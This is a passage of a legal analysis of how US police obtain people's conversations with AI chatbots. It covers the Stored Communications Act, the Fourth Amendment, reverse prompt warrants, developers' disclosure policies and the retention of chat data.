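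In Heppner, Rakoff cited Stein's order for his sentence about privacy interests, but he quoted only two fragments of it, and the words "do not have substantial privacy interests" are his own. Stein was deciding what one company had to show another in a civil suit, where a judge weighs the usefulness of evidence against the burden of producing it. Removing names helped make that burden acceptable. A detective who asks for a suspect's chats, however, wants the conversations of one identified person.

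If police sought a deleted chat that the company still had, the government might compare it to trash. In California v. Greenwood (1988), the Supreme Court let officers search garbage bags that a man had left at the curb, because animals, children and snoops could get into them and he had put them out for a stranger to collect. The comparison fails because passers-by have no access to OpenAI's servers. Warshak is much closer, since the court there protected copies of emails that NuVox would normally have deleted.

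Deleting a chat can still keep it from the police in practice, but only if the user does it early enough. OpenAI may keep deleted data if, for example, it has received a lawful subpoena, so if someone clears his history after the police have started asking for it, the company may still have it.

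## What does federal statute require, and when do conversations reach the police without a warrant?

Police who want a chat log already have to deal with a federal statute, the Stored Communications Act, whatever the courts decide about Katz. Congress passed it in 1986, when no court had settled whether the Fourth Amendment protected messages and files on a company's computers. The Act limits what a company may voluntarily disclose about its customers and sets the legal process police need to compel disclosure.

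### A statute for the computers of 1986

The Act applies to two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets its users "send or receive" messages, as an email company does. A remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services." For example, in the 1980s a hospital without a large computer could send its records over a telephone line to a company that processed them and returned the results. One company can provide both services. An email provider acts as an electronic communication service while it delivers a message, and many courts treat it as a remote computing service once the customer has read the message and left it on the server.

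Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, police need a warrant to get content that an electronic communication service has held in "electronic storage" for 180 days or less. The statute defines electronic storage as temporary storage on the way to a recipient or storage for backup. After 180 days, police can use any method allowed for a remote computing service. They can get the content with a warrant without notifying the customer, or with a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer first or have grounds to delay the notice.

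The 180-day limit made some sense when storage was expensive and the owner of a message left on a server for six months had probably forgotten it. Applied to chat logs, the limit would let police in August get a January conversation more easily than a July one, although the user may care about both equally.

To get the court order, which investigators used against both Warshak and Carpenter, police must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the data are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation.

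| What police want | The least the Act requires | What police need in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Content in electronic storage for up to 180 days | Warrant | Warrant |
| Older content, or content at a remote computing service | Subpoena or court order, with notice to the customer | Warrant, since Warshak |
| Other records about the customer | Court order | Court order, or a warrant for phone location data |
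| Name, address, session times, IP addresses, length of service, payment details | Subpoena | Subpoena |

Police do not have to notify the customer when they request the records in the last two rows. While they prepare their paperwork, they can also require a provider, without a judge's approval, to preserve the data it already has for 90 days, and for another 90 if they renew the request. If a user clears his history the day after a preservation request, the provider still keeps a copy. Anthropic received seven preservation requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts.

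The Act is weakest on remedies. A customer can sue over a violation, but the Act allows no other remedy unless the violation is also unconstitutional. If police obtain a defendant's chats with the wrong kind of legal process, the defendant cannot have them excluded on that ground alone and has to rely on the Fourth Amendment.

### Are prompts and answers "contents"?

The warrant rules protect a chat log only if the Act covers it. The Act's definition of an electronic communication includes almost any transfer of writing, images, sounds or data over a wire. "Contents" means any information about the communication's "substance, purport, or meaning." A prompt seems to fit both definitions easily. The obvious objection is that a communication needs somebody at the other end.

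Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado, who formerly oversaw Google's responses to police requests, reject that objection. In a passage quoted in slides from a Stanford course, they argue that information can be an electronic communication "even if there is no second party or communicant." They reason that Congress knew in 1986 that customers would upload data for their own use, to store it or have a computer process it, so a prompt to an AI service qualifies too. According to Pfefferkorn, they would treat AI companies as remote computing services at the least.

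Pfefferkorn agrees and goes a little further. She thinks developers count as one or both kinds of provider, and that the assistant's answers are contents as plainly as the prompts are. The text of the Act supports her view of the answers more strongly than she claims. Its rules for remote computing services cover material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent in. In 1986 that might have been a payroll that a computing company calculated from a list of hours and wages. ChatGPT also creates its answers by processing what the customer sent. The answers therefore fit more easily under the Act than under the Fourth Amendment cases, where it matters that the developer's own system wrote them.

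Federal investigators have acted as if the Act applies. In the Maine case in which agents made OpenAI identify a user from his prompts, the agent's sworn statement cited the Act's provisions on compelled disclosure. Pfefferkorn suggests treating that as a concession that the Act applies, but admits that the agent may have copied the paragraph from a template for email warrants. The FBI also used a warrant to get a stalking suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. That warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown. Neither example proves much about the statute, because a warrant is sufficient under any reading of it, and agents who get one don't have to decide which reading is right.

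### The case against coverage

The strongest argument that chat logs fall outside the Act rests on a limit in its rules for remote computing services. Those rules protect content only if the provider holds it "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" and the customer has not authorized the provider to access it for other services. A prosecutor could argue that training new models on consumer chats is product development, so the developer does not hold the chats solely to serve the user.

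A California appeals court accepted an argument like this in July 2024. A man charged with murder had subpoenaed Snap and Meta for the victim's messages, and the companies replied that the Act forbade them to comply. The court disagreed because both companies could use their customers' content for their own business purposes. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, called the ruling "a whopper of a decision" that upset decades of settled understanding. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling, so it is better evidence of how a judge might reason than of what the law is.

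Because most free online services use customers' data for something besides storage, the ruling's reading would exclude many stored communications from a statute about stored communications. A developer could also argue that training improves the processing service its customers use. But the limit is in the statute's text, and a judge who reads statutes literally may find it hard to set aside.

The rules for electronic communication services might not protect the user. Once ChatGPT has answered a prompt, the saved conversation is no longer in transit, and it is hard to call it a backup when it is the only copy. Courts have disagreed for twenty years about whether an email that the recipient has opened still counts as backup storage, and it is harder to make that argument for a chat log.

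If neither set of rules covers the log, the Act would not stop a developer from giving it to anyone, and a grand jury could demand it with an ordinary subpoena and no notice to the user. The only obstacles would be the Constitution, state law and the developer's policy. Business accounts would probably keep the Act's protection because developers do not train on their chats by default. The Act would then protect a law firm's chats but not those its clients have on personal accounts.

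Congress could remove the doubt by ending the surviving power to compel content without a warrant. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) propose a single warrant rule for all content. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to require a warrant for email, but the bill died in the Senate.

### State warrant laws

Some states have passed their own laws. California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act, in force since 2016, requires state and local police to get a warrant, or an equivalent order from a judge, for electronic communications held by a service provider. It also covers much non-content data, such as the time and place of a communication, but not basic subscriber details. The law fits chatbots better than the 1986 Act because its definition of a provider includes services that store communication information, without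 the federal limit on what else the company does with that information.

It also lets a defendant ask a court to exclude evidence that police obtained in violation of it, a remedy the federal Act lacks. After an emergency disclosure, police must go to a judge within three court days to justify it. Texas has required warrants for stored email since 2013, and Utah passed a broad law in 2019 that covers data people send to outside companies.

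These laws bind state officers but not federal agents, so the FBI can ask OpenAI, a California company, for a Californian's chats under federal rules alone.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI requires a warrant before it discloses content, which resolves most of the statutory doubt in the user's favor. Its policy for government requests also requires each request to identify the account unambiguously and specify a time period. If a court order forbids OpenAI to tell the user, the company notifies the user once the order expires.

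Anthropic gives a search warrant as its example of a demand for content, and lists subpoenas and certain court orders as ways to get account information. It promises to challenge demands that are too broad, and encourages agencies to ask the customer directly where they can. Google has required a warrant for the contents of Gmail and similar accounts for more than a decade, citing the Fourth Amendment. It would presumably also require one for conversations with its chatbot, Gemini.

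xAI has left itself more room. Pfefferkorn quotes its policy as requiring "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant," without tying content to a warrant. That wording doesn't show that xAI gives chats to police on a subpoena, and the one disclosure she describes involved a warrant. It does mean that a Grok user cannot point to a promise like OpenAI's.

OpenAI's reports show that the demands have grown quickly. Each cell below gives the number of requests received and, where published, how many led to disclosure and how many accounts those disclosures covered.

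| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43 led to disclosure, 114 accounts) | 13 (10, 17 accounts) | 1 (1, 1 account) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146, 307 accounts) | 75 (62, 84 accounts) | 10 (1, 1 account) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Content requests rose about elevenfold in a year and a half. They are still very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, though a single request can cover several accounts. Anthropic received far fewer. In the second half of 2025, it provided data in response to both content requests it received, which covered eight accounts, and to 7 of 20 non-content requests.

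Neither company includes national security demands in these counts, because the government allows them to publish only broad ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025. These demands include national security letters, which the FBI can issue without a judge's approval to learn who holds an account.

### Consent and emergencies

The police also don't need a warrant when the developer is free to disclose. The ban on voluntarily disclosing content, 18 U.S.C. § 2702, has nine exceptions. The simplest is consent. A user can authorize OpenAI to give his chats to a detective, although the Act lets the company refuse. For a remote computing service, the subscriber can also consent, and the subscriber on a workplace account is usually the employer.

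The consent exception also covers "an addressee or intended recipient" of a communication, so someone who emails a friend cannot stop the friend from letting the email company release the message. If OpenAI were the intended recipient of a prompt, it could arguably consent to its own disclosure, and the ban would have no effect for chatbots. That is a good reason for a court to reject this reading, since Congress would not have written a prohibition that a company could waive for itself. The Fourth Amendment arguments also divide over whether the developer is the recipient, so calling it the recipient could deprive the user of both constitutional and statutory protection.

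Another exception lets a provider give content to the government if the provider believes "in good faith" that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Congress loosened this test in 2002. Before then, the provider had to reasonably believe that the danger was immediate. Police can request disclosure under this exception but can't compel it. OpenAI asks the officer to explain why there is no time to get legal process. It seems to apply its rule strictly, since it disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in the second half of 2025.

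Even if the Fourth Amendment protects chat logs, the police usually wouldn't need a warrant in a real emergency, because courts have long allowed warrantless searches to save a life. The cases are harder when the developer's own staff find a conversation that frightens them and nobody has asked the developer for information.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its software flagged her messages and its staff looked into them. She opened another account and kept using the service, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

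OpenAI had considered reporting the first account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but concluded that her messages did not show an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, which was its test at the time. After the shooting, the company told the Canadian government that it had relaxed the test so that it could refer a user who had not spelled out a target, a method and a date, and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police.

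American law did not require OpenAI to warn the police. The emergency exception only permits disclosure, and its wording doesn't fit this case well. A company that saw troubling messages eight months before any attack might doubt that they showed an emergency requiring disclosure "without delay." The Act also defines a governmental entity as an American one, so a company that read it strictly would have sent its warning to the FBI and relied on the FBI to pass it on.

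The other exceptions are no better. One lets a provider tell police about content that appears to concern a crime, but only if it obtained the content "inadvertently." A company whose software looks for threats does not find them inadvertently. So if the Act covers ChatGPT, it limits when OpenAI can report its users, and a looser referral policy brings the company closer to that limit. If it doesn't, OpenAI can report whatever it likes, subject to its own privacy policy.

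OpenAI has argued that the Stored Communications Act does apply to ChatGPT. Victims, their families and the British Columbia government are suing the company in California, and OpenAI asked the court to keep the chat logs sealed, citing the Act, the RCMP investigation and the province's privacy law. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused. The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, the province opposed it, and much of the material had already appeared in the press. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the logs released on December 8, except for conversations about making explosives and other weapons, which the parties must try to address in a narrower proposal.

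A prosecutor will cite this ruling, but it carries less weight than it may seem to. Corley was deciding whether OpenAI had given compelling reasons to keep court records from the public, and OpenAI had the burden of proof. She found that OpenAI had not made its case, but she did not hold that the Act excludes chatbots. She also had no occasion to consider what police would need to get the same logs from OpenAI. Still, OpenAI was better placed than any other company to argue that the Act covers its product, and it failed to persuade a federal judge.

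### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Federal law does require reporting in one area. A provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The largest companies face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report. An exception in the Stored Communications Act permits these reports. The reporting duty applies to the same two kinds of provider that the Act covers, so a company that denied being either would also be denying that it had to report.

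The law does not require companies to look for the material, but many do. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made about 160 reports for every government demand it received for user data. According to OpenAI, a report can include the material itself and information about the user and the child, and NCMEC reviews the report and sends it to the police. This is by far the most common route from an AI company to the police, and no judge sees the material before an officer does.

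### How far police may look at what a company found

A company that reads its customers' chats on its own initiative does not violate the Fourth Amendment, but the police who receive its report still might. The private-search doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in United States v. Jacobsen (1984), governs what they may do with the company's discovery. In that case, Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, cut open a tube inside it and saw plastic bags of white powder. They put the bags back and called the Drug Enforcement Administration, whose agent took them out again without a warrant. The Court held that removing the bags was not a search, because the employees had already ended the owner's privacy in what they saw. The government may repeat a private search without a warrant, but it needs one to go further.

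When a private company searches with software, it is hard to define what the company saw. Email companies compute a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each file and compare it with the hashes of known abuse images. In United States v. Ackerman (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the email to NCMEC without opening it, and an analyst there opened the message and all four attachments. In an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was acting as part of the government or as its agent, and that its search went further than AOL's. Ackerman later lost under the good-faith exception.

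The appeals courts disagree about the simpler case in which an officer opens only the file that matched. In United States v. Miller (2020), which is unrelated to the bank customer's case of the same name, the Sixth Circuit held that a Kentucky detective did not conduct a search by opening two files that Google's system had matched. Someone at Google had presumably looked at the same images before adding their hashes to its database, so the detective was virtually certain to find those images in the files.

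The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in United States v. Wilson (2021), also unrelated to the earlier case of that name. Google had reported four images from Luke Wilson's email account without anyone at the company looking at them. An officer opened them and saw exactly what Google's report had described only in general terms. The court held that he needed a warrant. A California state court had already upheld Wilson's conviction on the same facts. In 2024, the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth, ruling for Ryan Maher on his expectation of privacy.

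The Ninth Circuit's view matters more for chats. A hash can match an uploaded image but hardly ever a conversation, because long conversations are almost never identical. To find threats, developers rely on software that estimates how dangerous a message is, and it sometimes flags novelists and worried parents who ask about violence. An officer who reads a flagged chat that nobody at the company has opened will learn far more than he could from the flag. Even the Sixth Circuit's reasoning would not cover this, because it depended on near certainty about the file.

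If an OpenAI reviewer has read the conversation, police can read the same text without a warrant, but the company's report does not permit them to read the rest of the account. If the reviewer read three flagged exchanges and the company sent six months of logs, an officer could read only those three without a warrant under the reasoning in Ackerman.

Developers can increasingly use an AI model as the reviewer, and no court has considered that. Suppose a model reads the whole log and writes a summary for the police. If Tokson is right that reading by a machine does not reduce the user's privacy, the user would keep all of his privacy in the log, and an officer who opened it would be conducting a search. If a court instead treated the model as an employee of the developer, as the Supreme Court in Smith treated the telephone exchange as an operator, the officer would not be conducting a search,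 and the police could read without a warrant whatever the company's software had already read.

### When a company acts for the government

The private-search doctrine applies only if the company acted for itself. If the government has a big enough role in the search, the company becomes its agent and the Fourth Amendment applies to the company's own search. Courts usually ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the police or had its own reasons.

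Appeals courts have repeatedly found that email companies scan for abuse images for their own reasons, such as keeping customers and advertisers, even though the companies must report what they find. AI developers can make the same argument about scanning conversations. OpenAI, which faces dozens of lawsuits, does not want a reputation for helping people plan murders. A standing arrangement to pass threats on to the police would not by itself defeat that argument. But if a detective asked the company to watch a named suspect's conversations for the next month and send him anything useful, the company would plainly be working for him.

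Legislation could change which private searches count as government action. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court held that private railroads were acting for the government when they tested crews for drugs under federal rules. This included tests that the rules permitted but did not require, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted access to the results.

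Pressure for a duty to warn is growing. In a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. If a court recognized or a legislature created a duty that covered only threats the company happened to find, as with abuse images, the company would probably remain a private party. A law requiring developers to search every conversation for threats would be much closer to Skinner, and a defendant could then argue that the government had searched his chats before any officer read them.

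## What must a warrant for AI conversations contain, and what follows if it is defective?

If a court ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain a chat log from a developer, police would need a warrant. OpenAI already requires one before it releases content, so the value of the ruling would depend largely on how strict judges are about the warrant's contents and on what they do when those contents are inadequate.

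### A known person's account

In Chatrie, the U.S. Supreme Court restated the requirements of probable cause and particularity without applying them. The material that officers seek must help them catch or convict someone, and the search must be "carefully tailored to its justifications." Courts usually judge that by how much space and time a search covers, and the Court said they must also take account of the technology.

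In the earlier example, a woman stole cash from a restaurant safe on a Friday. A colleague tells the police that on Saturday she asked ChatGPT whether a bank can trace old notes, which links the theft to her account. A careful warrant would name the theft and cover conversations from, say, two weeks before that Friday until the day the police questioned her. It would let officers keep only what concerns the safe, the money and her plans. A warrant for "all ChatGPT records" would also cover three years of questions about her divorce and her son's homework.

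The date limit is fairly easy to apply to messages because the developer records when each one arrived. But a conversation may run for months, so the warrant should apply the limit to each message, not just to the conversation. The assistant's memories are harder to limit by date, since a note saved last week may summarize something the user said two years ago.

The subject limit is much harder to apply, because somebody has to read a conversation to learn what it is about. Federal rules let officers copy electronic data first and sort it later, so a developer may send everything in the date range and leave agents to look for the relevant parts. The subject limit then restricts what agents may keep more than what they see. If they find obvious evidence of another crime while searching within the warrant's terms, they can generally use that too. A judge could order the developer to send only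 conversations containing certain words, but people describe a theft to a chatbot in many ways, and a relevant conversation might contain none of those words.

Date limits are therefore the main way to narrow a warrant for AI conversations, and judges should be reluctant to approve one without them. The speakers in Perkins Coie's panel report thought courts would more readily accept narrow demands for chats than broad keyword or geofence warrants. Seymour, the Colorado case that requires "scrupulous exactitude" for expressive material, also supports strict limits.

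Sometimes the link between the crime and the account is obvious, because the suspect allegedly used the assistant to commit the offense. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes a man accused of a long campaign against the husband of a woman he knew, including false reports to the husband's employer and threats made in his name. In January 2026 the FBI obtained a warrant for the man's Grok conversations, which yielded prompts that had produced about 200 pornographic videos of a woman closely resembling the wife. The FBI says he also used Grok to write a complaint to the employer. Few judges would hesitate over probable cause in such a case, but the warrant remains under seal, so nobody outside the case can check its limits.

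### Kim's attempt to stop a warrant

Suspects usually learn of a warrant for their data after the company has complied, but Richard Kim found out in time to object. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan had charged Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, with lying to investors about their money and then misappropriating it. Lee (2026), in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*, reports that on June 15, 2026, about six weeks before the trial date, Kim's lawyers asked Judge Lorna Schofield to quash a demand to OpenAI, which Lee calls a subpoena but the judge's order calls a warrant. They argued that the demand was too broad, had the wrong dates, and would reveal privileged work and the substance of Kim's talks with them. The same day, Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled.

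Kim said he had used AI tools for "case-related research," according to Suarez and Mieczkowski. The government answered that a chatbot is not a lawyer, gives no legal advice and offers no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Judge Rakoff had held much the same in Heppner four months earlier. Schofield refused to quash the warrant. She did not decide the privilege argument, but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later.

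A judge has good reason to wait to rule on privilege, since it depends on the content of each conversation and nobody had yet produced the conversations. But if the trial prosecutors read a defendant's notes about his defense, a later ruling that the notes were privileged cannot make them forget. Courts often deal with this by having government lawyers from outside the case sort the material first. In a case like Kim's, a tight date limit would avoid much of the problem, because conversations about trial strategy mostly come after the charges, while evidence of the fraud mostly comes before them.

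### The Maine warrant

In Kim the government knew whose account it wanted, but in the Maine case, whose records a court unsealed in October 2025, it did not know its suspect's name. Homeland Security Investigations had spent years trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that distributed child sexual abuse material. While chatting online with an undercover agent, the administrator described how he used ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and some of the responses.

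Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* notes that these prompts appeared to have nothing to do with the crimes. They were useful because they were unusual, like the question about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek. The government asked OpenAI for the user's name, address and payment data, and for details of their other conversations. Forbes, which found the records, called this the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet.

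This was a reverse prompt warrant, but Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, thinks it was properly drawn because it sought a single person whom the agents already had good reason to suspect. It covered only an account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy responses, so an innocent match was highly unlikely. Suarez and Mieczkowski go further, classing it with ordinary targeted warrants such as the one in Kim.

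They are right about whom the agents were looking for. It is less clear whether the agents needed his other conversations, and the harmless prompts do not help justify that part of the warrant. The best argument for it is that those conversations might have confirmed who he was or shown how he ran the sites. A judge could have approved the name and payment details first and required a second application for the rest, and the Fourth Amendment allows judges to do this in future cases.

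### When the police have only a prompt

A demand that names only a prompt would be quite different from the one in Maine. Suppose someone has poisoned a man and the police have no suspect. They guess that the killer consulted a chatbot, so they ask OpenAI for every user who asked about that poison in the month before the death. The prompt would be their only reason to suspect anybody, whereas in Maine the suspicion came from the undercover conversations and the prompt merely located the account.

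Pfefferkorn cites Brian Owsley, a former federal magistrate judge, who objected that keyword warrants for Google searches reverse the usual order of an investigation. Police traditionally start with a suspect, show probable cause, and then look for more evidence about that person. Pfefferkorn's example is a warrant for everyone who searched for a certain street address, which might catch an arsonist but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

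Defenders of such warrants can answer that the Fourth Amendment requires probable cause to search a place, not suspicion of its owner. The government made a similar argument in Chatrie, saying it had probable cause to believe that Google held information that would help solve the robbery. Much depends on what counts as the place. If it is the company's database, the police can almost always meet that requirement, because a large enough database probably contains a trace of any crime. If each account is a separate place, they need a reason to look in each one.

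The second view seems better. In Ybarra v. Illinois (1979), police with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender also searched the customers. The Supreme Court held that the warrant did not allow this, because being in the tavern gave no reason to suspect them, and each customer had his own Fourth Amendment rights. The majority in Chatrie said a user reasonably sees his emails and documents as his own. If chat logs belong in the same category, people who share a server should each have their own Fourth Amendment rights too.

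Warrants for AI conversations also have a practical problem that geofence warrants never had, because a phone is either inside the circle or outside it, while people can ask the same question in thousands of ways. If the developer searches for exact words, it may well miss the killer. If it searches by meaning, an AI model has to interpret everybody's conversations and pick out the ones that are close enough, and the police will have trouble describing precisely in advance what they want. Pfefferkorn asks what OpenAI can search for, how far back, and how it would apply its rule that a request must unambiguously identify the account. She also asks whether prosecutors will seek out a friendly judge.

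### An illustration: how many innocent accounts would match?

The numbers in this example are invented. Assume a developer has 100 million accounts in the United States, the warrant covers 30 days, and software finds every match. The expected number of innocent matches is the number of accounts multiplied by the share of innocent users who typed matching text in that period.

| What the warrant names | Assumed share of innocent accounts that match | Innocent accounts returned, on average |
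|---|---|---|
| A long and very odd request | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 |
| Any question that mentions one home address | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| A common question about a poison | 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 |

In the first row, which resembles the Maine case, the chance that no innocent account matches is about 90%. In the second row, if the culprit did type the address, the police receive about eleven accounts, each with roughly a 9% chance of being the culprit's. If the police are only guessing that the culprit used the service, and the guess has an even chance of being right, each account's chance falls below 5%. In the third row, each account's chance is about 1 in 5,000, which no judge should call probable cause.

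Small changes in the warrant can greatly increase the number of innocent accounts it covers. If people ask such questions at a steady rate, extending the period in the second row from a month to a year would raise that number from 10 to about 120. If the software in the third row also had to catch paraphrases, and those were ten times as common as the exact wording, the number in that row would rise to about 55,000.

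The second row is close to real cases. The warrant in Seymour, which named one Denver address and covered fifteen days, returned eight accounts. A list that short may look reasonable, and the police could cite its length to defend asking for a few IP addresses. With chats, though, the natural way to shorten the list further is to read what else each person said to the assistant. Strangers would then read the conversations of ten innocent people because they had asked about a house.

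### What courts have said about reverse searches

The strictest ruling on this kind of warrant is United States v. Smith (2024), in which investigators had used a geofence warrant to find suspects in a Mississippi robbery. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, held that geofence warrants, at least of the kind it described, are unconstitutional. Google had to search the records of all 592 million people with Location History to find the few phones near the crime, and the court compared this to the general warrants that the Fourth Amendment was meant to prevent.

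On that reasoning, the table above is irrelevant, because the constitutional violation occurs when the developer searches everyone's data, however few accounts the search returns. A strict reading of Smith would invalidate even the Maine warrant, since OpenAI presumably had to search many people's chats to find the one user who had asked about Sherlock Holmes. That seems too strict. Nobody learns anything about the users whose conversations the software passes over, and it's hard to say what they have lost. The Fifth Circuit's concern is stronger when the software has to interpret each conversation, and when the police have given no reason to think that any particular person did anything wrong.

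Justice Jackson's concurrence in Chatrie, which Justice Sotomayor joined, offers a more practical standard. Google had supplied data in three steps, first an anonymous list, then fuller records of movements, then names. Jackson would have held that at least the second and third steps violated the Fourth Amendment. The warrant stated only that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list." It neither required them to narrow it nor specified how they should choose, and no judge reviewed their choices. Jackson wrote that this gave the officers a "roving commission" to collect more data.

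Her objection fits a reverse prompt warrant closely. If a developer first sent an anonymous list of matching accounts, the officers should have to go back to a judge before choosing which users to identify or whose other chats to read. They would have to explain why a particular account on the list probably belongs to the culprit. This would take some time, but they could still pursue a hard case without opening the conversations of everybody on the list. However, only two justices signed the concurrence, and the majority expressly left the validity of each step to the Fourth Circuit.

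The case returned to that court when the Supreme Court sent down its judgment at the end of July 2026, and the court does not seem to have ruled on the warrant yet. On June 30, the day after Chatrie, the justices also set aside geofence rulings from the highest criminal court in Texas and the Eleventh Circuit and told both courts to reconsider, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026). What these courts decide about the first step of a geofence search will be the closest guide to searching chats by prompt.

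### Winning on the search and losing the case

A judge who suppresses a defendant's chats can also suppress evidence that the police found because of them, and that evidence often matters more. In his Chatrie dissent, Justice Alito noted that the location data may have led to a gun matching the one in the robbery, nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller, and a confession. Excluding all of that would leave the prosecution with little evidence.

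The good-faith exception usually keeps courts from excluding evidence obtained under a defective warrant. The Supreme Court created it in United States v. Leon (1984), reasoning that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and that there is little to deter when an officer gets a warrant from a judge and follows it, because a defect in the warrant is mainly the judge's mistake. The trial judge in Chatrie admitted the location data on this ground.

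Alito listed four ways around the exception. The defendant can show that:

- the officer's sworn statement was knowingly or recklessly false;
- the judge merely rubber-stamped the application;
- the statement was "bare bones";
- the warrant was so plainly deficient that no reasonable officer would have relied on it.

A chatbot user might get the evidence suppressed if the officer had sworn only that he had a ChatGPT account, or if the warrant covered his entire chat history without naming a crime. He would probably fail if the warrant named the crime but covered two years of chats when two months would have been enough. A judge could find that warrant too broad and still admit the evidence because the officer reasonably relied on it.

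The good-faith exception is stronger when the technique is new. Alito thought Chatrie's chance of suppression was "virtually zero," partly because the Supreme Court had never explained how to write a warrant for location data, so officers could not have known theirs was defective. The same reasoning will apply to the first defendants who challenge reverse prompt warrants. In the Fifth Circuit, Jamarr Smith and his co-appellants persuaded the court that the warrant was unconstitutional, but their convictions stood. The ruling should help later defendants in the circuit's three states, because officers there can hardly claim not to know that such warrants are invalid.

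This can leave bad warrants in use for a long time. Chatrie's *Reply Brief* (2025) argued that, on the government's theory, geofence warrants would never get Supreme Court review, because a judge signs every one and the signature alone would be enough for good faith. The majority replied to Alito that Leon lets judges decide the constitutional question first, to guide officers and magistrates in future, and that the Fourth Circuit could consider good faith afresh in light of its opinion. But judges don't have to decide the constitutional question, and in Tokson's count of decisions applying Carpenter, many did not.

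If officers obtained the chats with only a subpoena, the defendant would be in a better position. Officers could still argue that they had relied on the Stored Communications Act, as the agents in Warshak did. That argument was already weak after Warshak and should be weaker since Chatrie, though no court has yet explicitly said that chats need a warrant.

Suppression does not help innocent users whose accounts turn up in a reverse search, because the government will never put them on trial. They may not learn that officers read their conversations. If they do learn of it and sue under the Stored Communications Act, good-faith reliance on a warrant is a complete defense. Most people's main protection is therefore the judge's review of the application before the search. If the judge approves every application, a favorable ruling under Katz would protect them very little.

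### What a developer can do

A developer can object to a demand before complying, which is often the only chance anyone has to narrow it. Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) describes an objection by Google that stayed secret for about three years. The Justice Department was investigating pipe bombs planted near the Washington headquarters of both main political parties on the eve of the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Google cooperated with earlier warrants, but in 2023 the department demanded the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the two headquarters. Google fought that demand in court as "grossly overbroad," arguing that complying would expose innocent people to scrutiny over politically oriented searches.

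An AI company could make the same objection, and more strongly where the prompts concern protest, abortion or immigration status, which are among Pfefferkorn's examples. It could also insist on an anonymous list first, as Google did with geofences. It can tell the user about the demand when the law allows, so that the user can go to court as Kim did, and it can contest a gag order. But fighting every demand is expensive, and the company may never hear from the people it protects. Users can't make the company fight a demand, and they seldom know whether it did.

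The more reliable protection is for the company not to hold the data. Demands can grow quickly when it does. According to U.S. Supreme Court figures, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber also received them, but only Google is known to have responded. Geofence warrants to Google lost their purpose in July 2025, when it moved Location History onto users' devices.

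An AI developer could copy part of this. Its servers have to process a prompt to answer it, but they don't have to keep the conversation. The history could be stored on the user's phone, and the server could erase its copy within hours. The police would then have to get the phone, usually with a warrant for a particular person, and a search of everyone's prompts would find almost nothing.

The developer would give up a good deal. Users would find it harder to move conversations between devices and would lose their history if they lost their phone. The company would have less data for training and for investigating threats that its software flagged. After the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, governments are more likely to ask why a company kept too little than why it kept too much. Google Maps could keep working without a central archive of everyone's movements. AI developers believe they need at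 least some record of what people say to their models, and the police will be able to ask for that record as long as it is kept.
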